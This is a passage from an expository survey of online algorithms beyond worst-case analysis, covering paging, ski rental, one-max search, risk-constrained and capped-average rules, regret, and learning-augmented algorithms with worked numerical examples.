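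For paging, the class contains every distribution in which no page has a probability above ε of being requested next, given all earlier requests. As Young recounts, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that LRU has the best ratio of any deterministic rule against this adversary, but did not determine the ratio's value. Young estimated the value to within roughly a factor of two. For k = 100, the ratio is at most 3.4 when ε is 0.5%, between 5.2 and 10.4 when ε is 1/101 (just under 1%), and at least 55 when ε is 2%.

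The low ratios apply only when the next request is very hard to predict. Real programs tend to return to pages they used recently, a pattern known as locality of reference. In a short loop, one page may be almost certain to come next. A class that includes such programs needs a large ε, which brings the bound close to k again. With a small ε, the model therefore excludes many of the orderly inputs on which LRU does well. Its bounds do distinguish LRU from flush-when-full, though the same upper bound applies to FIFO.

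Another restriction lets the adversary choose the requests but puts them in random order. The random order ratio compares a rule with the optimum on a random ordering of the same requests. Boyar, Favrholdt and Larsen attribute it to Kenyon in *The Relative Worst Order Ratio Applied to Paging*. One-max search shows how much this can help. Suppose the seller knows how many prices will come, lets the first half go by, and then accepts the first price higher than all of those. This strategy always finds the highest price if it falls in the second half and the second-highest falls in the first. With an even number of prices, this happens with probability slightly above 1/4, so the seller earns on average at least a quarter of the optimum, however widely prices vary. Without shuffling, the best deterministic guarantee is 1/100 of the optimum when the highest possible price is 10,000 times the lowest.

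Random order is a strong assumption. It excludes trends, and a seller in a steadily falling market who let the first half of the prices go by would miss the best ones. In paging, shuffling destroys locality of reference. If the adversary requests k + 1 pages equally often in a very long sequence, the shuffled sequence is close to the uniformly random one above, on which LRU and FIFO have the same expected number of faults.

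Emek, Gil and colleagues (2023) leave the input unchanged and improve the algorithm's random bits. In each round, with probability α, an all-knowing helper replaces those bits with the most useful ones. The marking algorithm then has a ratio of at most min(2H_k, 2/α). For a cache of 100 pages and α = 0.5, the bound falls from 10.4 to 4. The measure can show which randomised algorithms benefit most from slightly better random bits, but α does not correspond to anything an engineer could measure in a workload.

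### Comparing rules directly

Bijective analysis, which Angelopoulos, Dorrigiv and López-Ortiz proposed in 2007, compares two rules directly instead of measuring each against an optimum. Rule A is at least as good as rule B if, for every sufficiently large n, the sequences of n requests can be matched one-to-one so that A never has more faults on a sequence than B has on its partner. Equivalently, for every number j, A has j or fewer faults on at least as many of these sequences as B does.

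Without further assumptions, LRU and FIFO tie. Suppose there are N pages in total. Once the cache is full, k of the N possible next requests cause no fault, whichever pages the cache contains. At every step, both rules therefore have the same number of possible next requests that cause a fault, so they have equally many request sequences with any given number of faults. The same is true of every rule that evicts one page at a time, and only when it must. Flush-when-full does worse because its cache is often partly empty.

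Locality of reference breaks the tie. In 2005, Albers, Favrholdt and Giel measured it with a function f(n), the largest number of different pages in any n consecutive requests. The more slowly f grows, the more a program reuses the same pages. Angelopoulos and Schweitzer later proved that LRU is the only optimal rule under bijective analysis if the analysis is restricted to sequences consistent with such a function.

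The same function also gives an upper bound on LRU's fault rate. Let m be the length of the shortest run of requests that can contain k + 1 different pages according to f. LRU's fault rate in a long sequence is then at most (k − 1)/(m − 2). To see why, take a stretch with k − 1 faults, along with the request just before it and the fault just after it. If these k faults are all for different pages, and none is for the page requested just before the stretch, there are k + 1 different pages. Otherwise, LRU evicted a page and fetched it again, which also requires k + 1 different pages. Either way, there are at least m requests including the two at the ends, so the stretch contains at least m − 2. Roughgarden, in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms*, presents the work of Albers and colleagues as a model for this kind of research.

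For example, suppose the cache holds 8 pages and any n consecutive requests contain at most √n different pages, rounded up. Then m = 65 and the fault rate is at most 7/63, or about 11%, whereas the competitive ratio alone allows 100%. Using f improves both the prediction and the ranking, but someone has to measure f, and the bound fails if the program later changes its behaviour.

Relative worst-order analysis compares two rules by their performance on their own worst orderings of the same requests. Without any measure of locality, it shows that look-ahead to the next ℓ requests can improve LRU by a factor of up to min(k, ℓ + 1).

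### The risk in a single run

The expected ratio of a randomised rule doesn't show how much its cost varies from run to run, which matters to someone who will use the rule only a few times. Dinitz and colleagues therefore minimise the expected ratio subject to a tail constraint, which requires that for every season length, the chance of paying more than γ times the optimal cost is at most q.

Adding this condition to ski rental makes the best rule irregular. Suppose γ = 2 and the skis cost B. The skier may buy with total probability at most q between time 0 and B/2, at most q in the next B/4, at most q in the next B/8, and so on. When q is small, the best rule uses up this allowance early in each of the first few periods, and the probability of buying is then zero until the next period begins. For skis that cost 1,000, Dinitz and colleagues calculate that the best rule has five separate intervals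 in which the skier might buy when q = 0.19, and six when q = 0.18. Choosing at random between the break-even rule and the best unconstrained rule would also satisfy the constraint, but with a higher expected ratio.

A tail constraint limits how often bad outcomes occur but not how bad they are. Conditional value at risk takes both into account. It is the average cost over the worst share s of outcomes, so s = 1 gives the ordinary expectation, and the limit as s approaches 0 is the worst possible outcome. Christianson, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Online Algorithms*, divide this quantity by the offline optimum and take the largest value over all inputs. (They write δ for 1 − s.)

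The difference shows up in the earlier example of a 20-day season and skis that cost 100. The best randomised rule buys too soon about one time in eight. The rule therefore satisfies a constraint that allows a 15% chance of paying more than twice the optimum in that season, but its worst 15% of outcomes cost 97.6 on average, almost five times the optimum of 20.

Under conditional value at risk, which averages over only the worst outcomes, randomising quickly loses most of its advantage over the break-even rule as the share of outcomes counted shrinks. The break-even rule's ratio is always 2. The table uses continuous-time formulas from Christianson and colleagues.

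| Share of worst outcomes | Lower bound for any rule | Ratio of a simple randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.58 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.58 | 1.91 |
| 25% | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 10% | 1.998 | just under 2 |

If the skier can buy only at the start of a day and skis cost 100, the advantage disappears once s is 1/13 or less. In one-max search it disappears at s = 1/2, so a seller who cares only about the worse half of outcomes should use the deterministic square-root threshold.

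In some other problems, protecting against bad luck raises the expected ratio less. In online bidding, a bidder makes increasing bids until one reaches an unknown target, and pays the sum of all of them. The best deterministic ratio is 4 and the best expected ratio is e, about 2.72. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* proves that a randomised bidder can achieve e without ever paying more than 4.30 times the target. Lowering this limit to 4 raises the best expected ratio only to 2.89, which the bidder achieves by picking the first bid at random and then doubling it repeatedly. Kraakman, Krekelberg and colleagues (2026) independently found the same trade-off in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Randomized Online Bidding with Tail Constraints*. In ski rental, by contrast, setting the limit to the best deterministic ratio, which is 2, forces the expected ratio up to 2 as well.

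All these calculations concern the algorithm's own random choices, while the adversary still picks the input. They cannot measure how much a deterministic rule loses by being conservative, because its cost on a given input never varies. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) instead applies conditional value at risk to a predicted distribution of season lengths. This measures the risk of an unlucky season, but the result depends on the prediction.

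### How well the defence of the competitive ratio holds up

Defenders of the competitive ratio usually start by noting that it needs no data. Roughgarden points out that this suits general-purpose software, whose designers cannot know how people will use it. LRU's bound, for example, holds on any machine and for any program. Other rules need some information. The square-root seller must know the highest and lowest possible prices, and the guarantee fails if a price falls outside that range. An engineer deciding how much memory to buy also needs data, because a ratio does not predict the number of faults.

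Another argument is that the guarantee still holds when inputs are hostile or changing. The *Neural Paging* simulation gives some support for this. Its worst rule, which evicts the least frequently used page, kept pages that had been popular earlier but were no longer in use. This rule has no finite competitive ratio, so anyone choosing rules by their ratio would have avoided it. Against a hostile input, however, the protection depends on the size of the ratio. A skier with a ratio of 2 pays at most twice the optimum, but a ratio of 100 in paging permits a fault on every request when the optimum faults once in a hundred. Randomising lowers the ratio to H_k only if the attacker cannot find out what is in the cache. An attacker who finds out, perhaps by timing the responses, can request a missing page every time and push the ratio back up to at least k.

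The strongest defence of competitive analysis is that it has led to useful algorithms. Move-to-front was already in use when Sleator and Tarjan analysed it, so the theory only explained its success. Young's Landlord algorithm is better evidence. It manages a cache of files that differ in size and fetching cost, as in a web browser. Each file receives credit equal to its fetching cost when it enters the cache. When the cache needs room, Landlord reduces every file's credit in proportion to the file's size and evicts files that have no credit left. With a cache of size k, its total cost is at most k/(k − h + 1) times the optimum for a smaller cache of size h, which is the best possible bound for a deterministic rule. Cao and Irani analysed the algorithm independently and found that it also performs well in practice.

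When a program requests a file that is already in the cache, Landlord may restore the file's credit in full, in part or not at all. For files of equal size and cost, restoring it fully gives LRU and leaving it unchanged gives FIFO. Young expects the choice to matter in practice. Because the worst-case guarantee is the same in every case, a designer can choose how much credit to restore by testing the options on typical requests.

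## The lowest average cost under a cap on the ratio

Landlord leaves its designer a choice that does not affect the worst-case guarantee. A designer who accepts a somewhat weaker guarantee has many more rules to choose from, and can look for the one with the lowest average cost. Given a distribution D and a cap r on the competitive ratio, the task is to

minimise E[ALG(I)] over online algorithms, subject to ALG(I) ≤ r · OPT(I) for every input I.

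The average is over D, but the cap applies to every input, including those that never occur under D. If the cap r equals the best possible ratio, the solution is the rule with the lowest average cost among those that achieve that ratio. If r is large enough, the cap has no effect and the solution is the rule tuned to D. Designers of learned optimisers have since adopted the same constraint.

### Restricted rules in statistics

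Statisticians studied a similar problem long before computer scientists did. The risk of a statistical procedure is its expected loss, which depends on an unknown state of the world. In Abraham Wald's minimax theory, the statistician picks the procedure whose highest risk over all states is lowest. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed letting the highest risk exceed this minimum by up to a chosen amount and, within that limit, minimising the average risk under a distribution over the states guessed from experience.

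Suppose a factory estimates its rate of defects from 100 items, and the loss is the squared error. The minimax estimate moves the observed rate one eleventh of the way towards 50%. Its risk is 0.00207 whatever the true rate, much as the best randomised ski-rental rule has the same ratio in every season. The observed rate has a risk of up to 0.0025, but only 0.0005 if the true rate is 5%. If a factory usually sees about 5% defects, using the observed rate instead of the minimax estimate therefore cuts its average risk by about three quarters, while raising the highest risk by about a fifth.

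To find the best restricted procedure, the statistician mixes the guessed distribution with a second one that covers only the states where the procedure reaches the limit. Under suitable conditions, this procedure minimises average risk under the mixture with no limit imposed. A stricter limit gives the second distribution more weight. The same reasoning applies to randomised online rules, so a capped rule is chosen as if the inputs on which it reaches the cap were more common than they are.

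### The curve for a fixed buying day

In the two-season example (skis at 100, and seasons of 20 days with probability 0.9 or 300 days with probability 0.1), a skier who rents for k days and then buys has a competitive ratio of 1 + 100/k if k is at most 100, and 1 + k/100 otherwise. A cap of r therefore allows any k with

100/(r − 1) ≤ k ≤ 100(r − 1).

The average cost is 28 + 0.1k once k reaches 20, so the skier should buy as early as the cap allows. For r between 2 and 6, the lowest average is

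28 + 10/(r − 1).

A cap of 6 allows the tuned rule, which buys after 20 days, and a looser cap does not lower the average cost any further. The last two columns of the table give the average cost of the same rules if short seasons turn out longer than expected.

| Cap | Buy after | Average cost | Short seasons last 22 days | Short seasons last 26 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 days | 38.0 | 39.8 | 43.4 |
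| 3 | 50 days | 33.0 | 34.8 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 33.3 days | 31.3 | 33.1 | 36.7 |
| 5 | 25 days | 30.5 | 32.3 | 125 |
| 6 | 20 days | 30.0 | 120 | 120 |

The curve is steep at first and then nearly flat. Raising the cap from 2 to 3 saves 5.0, more than half of the conservativeness cost of 8, while raising it from 5 to 6 saves 0.5. That last step also removes the margin that protects the skier from a two-day error in the estimate. A cap of 3 or 4 looks sensible here because it gets most of the saving and still leaves the skier renting well past day 20.

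The margin is accidental, though. If short seasons lasted 50 days, a skier under a cap of 3 would buy just as they ended, leaving no margin. The curve shows how much a cap raises the average cost, but not whether the cap is worth it, which depends on how likely the designer thinks it is that the distribution is wrong. It also depends on whether ratios or amounts of money matter. Every rule in the table can exceed the optimal cost by at most 100, which happens when the season ends just after the purchase. A looser cap only lets that excess occur in a shorter season, where it is larger relative to the optimal cost.

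In one-max search, the curve can have steps. The earlier seller sees prices of 12, 20, 28 and 36 on 90% of days and 12, 20 and 10 on the rest, within limits of 10 and 40. A seller who guarantees a fraction α of the best price must accept any price above 10/α, because every later price might be 10. With α = 1/2, the seller may refuse 20 but must accept 28, which gives an average of 26.2, compared with 20 for the square-root rule. The average stays at 26.2 until α falls to 10/28, or about 0.357. The seller may then refuse 28 too, which raises the average to 33.4, the highest possible. Any guarantee strictly between 0.357 and 0.5 therefore provides less protection than 0.5 without raising the average.

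Kim and Fan propose a shortcut for ski rental, the clamp policy. It finds the best buying day without a cap, then moves it to the nearest day that the cap allows. This gives the right answer in the two-season example but not always. Suppose a season lasts 20 days with probability 0.8, 52 days with probability 0.05 and 300 days with probability 0.15. The best uncapped rule buys after 20 days, for an average cost of 40. With a cap of 3, the clamp policy buys after 50 days and averages 46, because it buys just before the 52-day seasons end. Buying after 52 days is also allowed and averages 41.4. Checking every allowed day avoids the problem and takes little computation.

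### Forecasts in place of probabilities

The first version for online problems came from finance and used no probabilities. In *A Risk‐Reward Framework for the Competitive Analysis of Financial Games* (al-Binali, 1999), an investor states a risk tolerance t and a forecast. If the best possible ratio is c, the investor accepts any rule with a ratio of at most t · c, and among these wants the one with the lowest ratio on the inputs that agree with the forecast. The reward is c divided by that lowest ratio.

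A skier with a tolerance of 1.5 accepts a ratio of up to 3. If the forecast is a season of at least 100 days, the skier should buy as early as that limit allows, which is after 50 days. If the forecast is right, the skier pays 150 instead of the optimal 100, a ratio of 1.5. The break-even rule would have a ratio of 2, so the reward is 2/1.5 = 4/3.

Al-Binali's main application concerns a trader who converts one currency into another while the exchange rate moves between known limits. The trader expects the rate to reach a certain level. Until it does, the trader converts just enough at each new high to stay within the tolerance if the rate then collapses, and keeps the rest to convert at the forecast rate.

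A forecast in this framework is only a set of inputs, with nothing to distinguish likely inputs from unlikely ones. *The on-line rental problem under risk-reward model with probabilistic forecast* (2011) adds probabilities, which brings the framework close to the capped-average problem.

In *Competitive Risk Aware Algorithm for k-min Search Problem*, Ahmad, Almazroi and colleagues applied al-Binali's idea to buying units of the German share index DAX30, using daily prices from 1998 to 2017. Their rule buys more than usual when the price falls near its expected minimum and less otherwise. It beat an existing rule in years such as 2001 and 2002 but lost to it in 2004 and 2007. Ahmad and colleagues call its overall performance "inconsistent". A cap limits how much a bad forecast can cost, but the investor still needs forecasts that are right often enough.

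### Randomised rules under the same cap

If the cap applies to expected cost, a skier can do better by randomising. With P(t) again standing for the probability of having bought by day t, the cap requires that, for every season of T ≤ B days,

B · P(T) ≤ (r − 1)T + ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt.

The probability with which the cap lets the skier buy grows with time, and it grows faster if the skier may already have bought. Kim and Fan find the best rule with a "water-filling" method. They consider only buying days whose average cost is at most a level h, and give these days as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the earliest. If the total is less than 1, they raise h, and if the cap would allow a total above 1, they lower it.

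In the two-season example, the best randomised rule never buys before day 20. It buys just after day 20 with probability (r − 1)/5, where r is the cap, then spreads the remaining probability over the following weeks as quickly as the cap allows. With a cap of 2, the probability of buying just after day 20 is 0.2, the skier is certain to have bought by about day 71, and the average cost is 32.2. The break-even rule, which is the only rule with a fixed buying day and a ratio of 2, has an average cost of 38.

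This saving depends on the short season's exact length. If short seasons last 22 days, the randomised skier pays an average of twice the optimum in them and 53.8 over all seasons, while the break-even skier averages 39.8 over all seasons. The cap also holds only in expectation. If a season ends just after day 20, the randomised skier has a one-in-five chance of paying six times the optimum.

Kim and Fan also tested other distributions of season length, with skis priced at 50 and a cap of 1.7, and found that the cap's effect on average cost varied widely. When seasons lasted 30 days with probability 0.7 and 120 days otherwise, their randomised rule cost only 4% more on average than the best uncapped rule. The excess was 16% for seasons spread evenly between 1 and 100 days, and 34% for a bell-shaped distribution centred on 50.

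### When the distribution is wrong

*Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (Cui and Dinitz, 2026) bounds the loss from using a wrong distribution, even when the size of the error is unknown. The error η is the earth mover's distance between the predicted and true distributions, which is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other, with each amount of probability multiplied by the number of days it moves. If short seasons, which have probability 0.9, last 22 days instead of 20, then η = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

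For any fixed buying day, Kim and Fan show that the average cost rises by at most B · η, or 180 in this case. (The rule that buys after 20 days actually rises by 90.) The algorithm of Cui and Dinitz has an expected cost that exceeds that of the best rule for the true distribution by at most the order of

min(max(η, 1) · √B, B log B).

With B = 100, the multiplier √B is 10 instead of 100, apart from a constant factor. But the algorithm may lose an amount of order √B even if the distribution is exactly right. If the distribution is badly wrong, the bound on the loss is of order B log B, whereas a break-even skier, who ignores the distribution, never loses more than B. Cui and Dinitz prove that no algorithm can substantially improve this trade-off.

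### One algorithm for random and hostile requests

An algorithm that handles a long series of requests can learn about them as it goes, without knowing their distribution in advance. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms with one guarantee for random requests and another for requests that an adversary chooses.

*Simultaneous Approximations for Adversarial and Stochastic Online Budgeted Allocation* (Mirrokni, Oveis Gharan and Zadimoghaddam, 2012) studies a search engine that sells advertisements. Each advertiser has a budget and bids on some of the queries, and the engine must assign each query to an advertiser as it arrives. Suppose advertisers A and B each have a budget of 100 and bid 1 on every query they want. Both want the first 100 queries, and only A wants the next 100. An engine that gives the first 100 to A earns 100, while the optimum is to give them to B and earn 200.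 The Balance rule assigns each query to the interested bidder with the largest fraction of its budget left. It splits the first 100 queries evenly, which leaves A enough budget for 50 more, and earns 150.

When all bids are equal and budgets are large compared with bids, Balance collects at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, about 63%, on any input. No online rule can guarantee more. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, Balance also comes arbitrarily close to the optimum if the queries arrive in random order.

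With unequal bids, the two goals conflict. The standard rule multiplies each bid by 1 − e^(−f), where f is the fraction of the bidder's budget that remains, and picks the advertiser with the highest score. An advertiser who bids 1 with 20% left scores 0.18 and loses to one who bids 0.50 with 80% left, who scores 0.28. The engine gives up half the immediate revenue in case it needs the first advertiser's budget later. Under random arrivals, it could have used earlier queries to estimate whether it was likely to need that budget. Mirrokni and colleagues show that the standard rule keeps its 63% guarantee and collects at least 76% of the optimum in random order. They also prove that no rule with the 63% guarantee can be sure of collecting more than 97.6% of the optimum in random order, so keeping the guarantee means giving up some revenue on some inputs of this kind.

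Real traffic is often a mixture of random and adversarial. Esfandiari, Korula and Mirrokni (2015), in *Online Allocation with Traffic Spikes*, give the example of breaking news, which causes a burst of unexpected searches in otherwise predictable traffic. They propose a model between the two extremes, because guarantees for each extreme imply little about performance on a mixture.

A more general method comes from Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*. Their algorithm, dual mirror descent, sets a price μ on a limited resource. For each request, it chooses the action with the highest value of

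reward − μ × resource used.

It then raises the price if the action used more than ρ, the total budget divided by the number of requests T, and lowers the price if the action used less. The algorithm does not need to determine whether the requests are random.

If requests are independent draws from one unknown distribution, the algorithm's expected shortfall from the offline optimum is of order √T. No online algorithm can beat the offline optimum, so the conservativeness cost is also at most of order √T, and per request it tends to zero. If an adversary picks the requests, the algorithm still earns at least a fraction ρ/b of the optimum, minus a term that grows more slowly than T, where b is the most that one request can use. With a budget of 1,000 units for 10,000 requests that each use up to one unit, this fraction is only a tenth.

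*Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger and Rasmussen, 2026) adapts the method to batteries that store electricity for the grid. The resource is the wear that the battery can take before its owner retires it, and each request is a day of trading. Unlike an advertising budget, this resource shrinks even when the battery is idle. The price is the total revenue so far divided by the total wear so far, plus a correction that follows the rule of Balseiro and colleagues.

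When days are random and independent, the expected shortfall is of order √(T log T). Against an adversary, the guaranteed fraction of the optimum is (ρ − a)/(b − a), where ρ is the daily wear budget, a is the wear on an idle day and b is the most wear possible in one day. If an idle day uses 1 unit, the hardest day uses 5 and the budget is 2 a day, the guarantee is a quarter of the optimum. The guarantee falls towards zero as the budget approaches the idle wear.

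In a single simulation of 2,000 rounds with artificial data, the best possible revenue was 173.9. The new algorithm earned 171.1 and plain mirror descent earned 166.1. A third method, which averages each day's ratio of revenue to wear, earned only 140.2. Days with no revenue count as much as busy days in that average, so the method set its price too low and wore the battery out early. Umenberger and Rasmussen leave tests with real prices and realistic wear to future work.

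### Regret and the competitive ratio

The shortfalls above are examples of regret, which is the difference between an algorithm's total cost or reward and that of a benchmark chosen with hindsight. Against an adversary, the usual benchmark is the best single action held throughout, which is weaker than the offline optimum. A data-centre operator's regret is then how much the bill exceeds that of the best constant number of servers. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average regret per step tends to zero.

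Low regret ensures a good average when some fixed action does well on the usual inputs, but not a good competitive ratio, because the best fixed action may be poor. For example, *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information* (2020) notes that in the control of physical systems, the best fixed linear policy can have a cost an order of magnitude higher than the offline optimum.

Andrew and colleagues concluded that no single algorithm for smoothed online convex optimisation can have both sublinear regret and a ratio that does not grow with T, even if actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and costs are linear. Their assumptions about what information the algorithm receives differ between theorems.

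The first theorem uses the usual timing for each measure. Regret uses the cost of an action chosen before the algorithm sees the cost function, while the ratio uses the cost of one chosen afterwards. The cost functions alternate between favouring 0 and favouring 1. To get a good ratio, the algorithm must move towards the point each function favours once it sees that function. But regret is calculated by applying the next cost function to that action, and the next function favours the opposite point. In another theorem, the algorithm must choose before seeing the cost function for both measures, and no algorithm can then achieve a constant ratio, even if it ignores regret.

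Andrew and colleagues offer a compromise between the ratio and regret for the usual timing, when actions lie on a line. Their algorithm multiplies the movement cost by θ when choosing actions, so it moves less. Its ratio is at most 1 + θ, and its regret is of order T/θ for θ up to √T. Over 10,000 steps, θ = 10 gives a ratio of at most 11 and regret of order 1,000, while θ = 100 gives a ratio of at most 101 and regret of order 100.

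In the remaining theorem, the algorithm sees each cost function before it acts, and movement counts, under both measures. Suppose that moving from 0 to 1 costs 1, and being at the wrong end costs 0.5 per step. The adversary begins with costs that favour 1. If the algorithm moves away from 0, the adversary then switches to costs that favour 0, and the algorithm incurs a higher cost than if it had stayed. If the algorithm stays near 0, the adversary continues for M steps. Staying then costs about M/2, while a planner could go to 1 and come back at a cost of only 2. Repeating this appears to force either regret proportional to T or a very large ratio.

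However, the proof considers only algorithms that do not beat the fixed action 0 in any segment of the input. An algorithm that moves partway towards 1 beats that action when the adversary continues for a long time, and these gains can offset its losses in other segments.

In *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, Daniely and Mansour (2019) consider problems with a finite number of states, where the algorithm sees each cost before choosing a state and incurs a further cost for moving between states. They convert any algorithm with ratio c into one with the same ratio and regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. Their method treats the original algorithm as the default and shifts weight to an alternative only as the alternative builds up a lead over the default, so the total loss relative to the default stays bounded.

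This result covers linear costs between 0 and 1, because an action of 0.3 can represent a 30% chance of being in state 1 rather than state 0. It therefore covers the adversary's cost functions, so the third impossibility theorem cannot hold without its restriction on algorithms. The result doesn't affect the other two theorems, because they depend on the algorithm choosing before it sees the cost.

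For paging, Daniely and Mansour obtain a ratio of 2H_k together with low regret relative to the best fixed set of pages over every stretch of requests. The low regret is useful if requests are independent draws from one distribution, because keeping the k most popular pages then causes at most twice as many page faults as the best rule. But the regret bound becomes informative only over stretches longer than about k² log(nT), where n is the number of pages and T is the number of requests. With 100 pages in the cache, 10,000 in total and a million requests, that is about 230,000 requests even if the hidden constant is only 1.

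*Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (2022) combines the two goals for linear systems with known dynamics, such as a vehicle that must hold its course against unpredictable disturbances. It measures regret against a class of control policies instead of a fixed action, and the class includes a close approximation to the controller with the best competitive ratio. An algorithm with low regret against the class therefore nearly matches that ratio too. The guarantee is a little weaker than a standard ratio because it allows an additive term that grows with T, though no faster than about √T.

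Another approach is to change algorithms partway through. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) applies this to choosing among k options whose rewards increase with use. One known algorithm has sublinear regret when the options improve in a regular way, but on other inputs it may collect only about 1/k of the optimal reward. A second guarantees about 1/√k of the optimal reward on every input, but can have linear regret on inputs where the first does well. The combined algorithm starts with the first and falls back on the second, using data from earlier problems to decide when to switch.

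## Adding predictions of unknown quality

A designer often has a forecast for the current case, such as a model's estimate of how long this season will last, without knowing how far to trust it. A learning-augmented algorithm takes such a prediction as an extra input. It should perform almost as well as the optimum if the prediction is right, and its competitive ratio must stay bounded even if the prediction is badly wrong.

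Spaeh and Ene credit Mahdian, Nazerzadeh and Saberi with the first algorithm of this kind, published in 2007 for a problem in search advertising. The subject took its present form in 2018, when *Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) set out a general framework and applied it to caching. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) applied the idea to ski rental and job scheduling; its first version also appeared in 2018. Both papers treat the predictor as a black box and assume nothing about how often or how badly it errs.

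### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Let ALG(I, y) be an algorithm's cost on input I with prediction y, or its expected cost if the algorithm is randomised. Let η(I, y) be the prediction's error, which is zero when the prediction is exact. The algorithm has consistency c if

ALG(I, y) ≤ c · OPT(I) whenever η(I, y) = 0,

and robustness r if

ALG(I, y) ≤ r · OPT(I) for every input I and every prediction y.

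Smoothness covers the errors in between. It is a bound of the form

ALG(I, y) ≤ f(η(I, y)) · OPT(I) for every I and y,

where the function f never decreases as the error grows.

Robustness is the competitive ratio against an adversary who chooses the prediction as well as the input, so requiring a robustness of r imposes a cap of r. A smoothness bound implies robustness only if f stays below some fixed number. In early work, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii use "robust" for what later authors call "smooth", and "competitive" for what later authors call "robust".

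Lykouris and Vassilvitskii illustrate the aim with a search through a sorted list. Ordinary binary search through a million entries takes about 20 steps. If a model predicts the entry's position, a computer can look there first, move towards the entry in jumps that double in size until it has passed it, and then use binary search on the stretch covered by the last jump. This takes about 2 log₂ η steps, where η is the distance between the predicted and true positions. An error of 16 places means about 8 steps, and the worst possible prediction means about 40.

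Lykouris and Vassilvitskii divide the total prediction error by the optimal cost. Without some such scaling, the error would double if the same requests arrived twice, although the predictor would be no worse. Dividing by the number of requests would also correct this, but padding the input with zero-cost requests would then dilute the error.

### A predicted season

For ski rental, let T be the actual length of the season, y the predicted length and η = |y − T|. The simplest rule is to trust the prediction, buying on the first morning if y ≥ B and otherwise renting throughout. Kumar and colleagues show that this costs at most OPT + η. If y and T fall on the same side of B, the skier pays the optimum. If y ≥ B but T < B, the skier pays B ≤ y = T + η = OPT + η. If y < B but T ≥ B, the skier pays T = y + η < B + η = OPT + η.

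The rule has consistency 1 and is smooth, with f = 1 + η/OPT, but it has no robustness. If skis cost 100 and the predicted season is 60 days, the skier never buys. If the season then lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays ten times the optimum, and the ratio keeps growing with a longer season.

Kumar and colleagues obtain a bound by having the skier hedge. They fix a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1 in advance, with smaller values for more trust. The rule, apart from rounding to whole days, is

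if y ≥ B, rent for λB days and then buy;

if y < B, rent for B/λ days and then buy.

To find the consistency, suppose the prediction is exact. A skier who expects a short season rents to the end and pays the optimum. A skier who expects a long one pays λB in rent and B for the skis, while the optimum is B. The consistency is therefore 1 + λ.

The worst case for robustness is a season that ends just after the skier buys. If a long season was predicted, the skier has paid λB + B and the optimum is λB. If a short season was predicted, the skier has paid B/λ + B and the optimum is B. The ratio is 1 + 1/λ in both cases.

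With B = 100 and λ = 1/2, the skier buys after 50 days if the prediction is long and after 200 days if it is short. The cost is at most 1.5 times the optimum if the prediction is right and at most 3 times if it is wrong. Al-Binali's risk-reward framework had already led to the same purchase after 50 days for a long forecast. The newer analysis adds a bound for predictions that are slightly wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most

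min(1 + 1/λ, 1 + λ + η/((1 − λ) · OPT)).

For λ = 1/2, the second expression is 1.5 + 2η/OPT, which reaches 3 once the error is three quarters of the optimal cost.

This bound is the reason the skier waits so long after a short prediction. Buying after B days instead of B/λ would leave the rule's consistency and robustness unchanged. But if the prediction is 99 days and the season lasts 101, a skier who buys on day 100 pays about 200, while one who plans to wait until day 200 pays 101. The longer wait protects against small errors but increases the loss in very long seasons.

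### Why the trade-off cannot be beaten

In *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, Wei and Zhang (2020) give a short proof that no deterministic rule improves on these two numbers. They note that the result had also appeared in two earlier papers.

Take any rule with a consistency of 1 + λ, where λ < 1, and let the prediction be a season of 3B days. If the prediction is right, the optimum is B, so the skier may pay at most (1 + λ)B. Renting to the end would cost 3B, so the skier must buy at some time k, which costs k + B in total. Hence k ≤ λB. The adversary now ends the season just after the purchase. The skier has paid k + B, the optimum is k, and the ratio is

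1 + B/k ≥ 1 + 1/λ.

For example, a skier with B = 100 who wants to pay at most 150 when a prediction of a long season is correct has to buy by day 50. If the season ends right after a purchase on day 50, the skier pays three times the optimum. Rounding to whole days lowers this bound to 2.94.

The argument uses only predictions of a long season, because when a short season is predicted, the break-even rule is already optimal if the prediction is right and has a ratio of 2 if it is wrong. In ski rental, trust and safety therefore conflict only over how early to buy when a long season is predicted.

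### Randomised skiers

A randomised skier can do better on both measures. Kumar and colleagues draw the buying time from a density proportional to e^(t/B), as in the best rule without predictions, but confine it to the first λB days after a long prediction and spread it over B/λ days after a short one. For large B this gives

consistency λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) and robustness 1/(1 − e^(−λ)).

With λ = 1/2 these are 1.27 and 2.54, compared with 1.5 and 3 for the deterministic rule. With λ = 1, both equal the familiar e/(e−1).

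Wei and Zhang prove that this is the best possible trade-off. Any rule with robustness r has a consistency of at least

r · ln(1 + 1/(r − 1)).

Their proof treats the probability of buying on each day as a variable in a linear program, since both requirements are linear in these probabilities. In continuous time, the formula also follows from the condition that a cap on expected cost places on P(t), the probability of having bought by time t. If the prediction is a very long season and it is right, delay only adds rent, so the best rule buys as fast as a cap of r allows. The condition then holds with equality and gives P(t) = (r − 1)(e^(t/B) − 1), which reaches 1 at time B · ln(1 + 1/(r − 1)). At that time the expected cost is r times the time elapsed, and it does not grow if the season continues. Dividing this cost by the optimum, B, gives the bound.

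| λ (deterministic rule) | Buying day, long / short prediction (B = 100) | Robustness | Deterministic consistency | Best randomised consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 25 / 400 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 1/2 | 50 / 200 | 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
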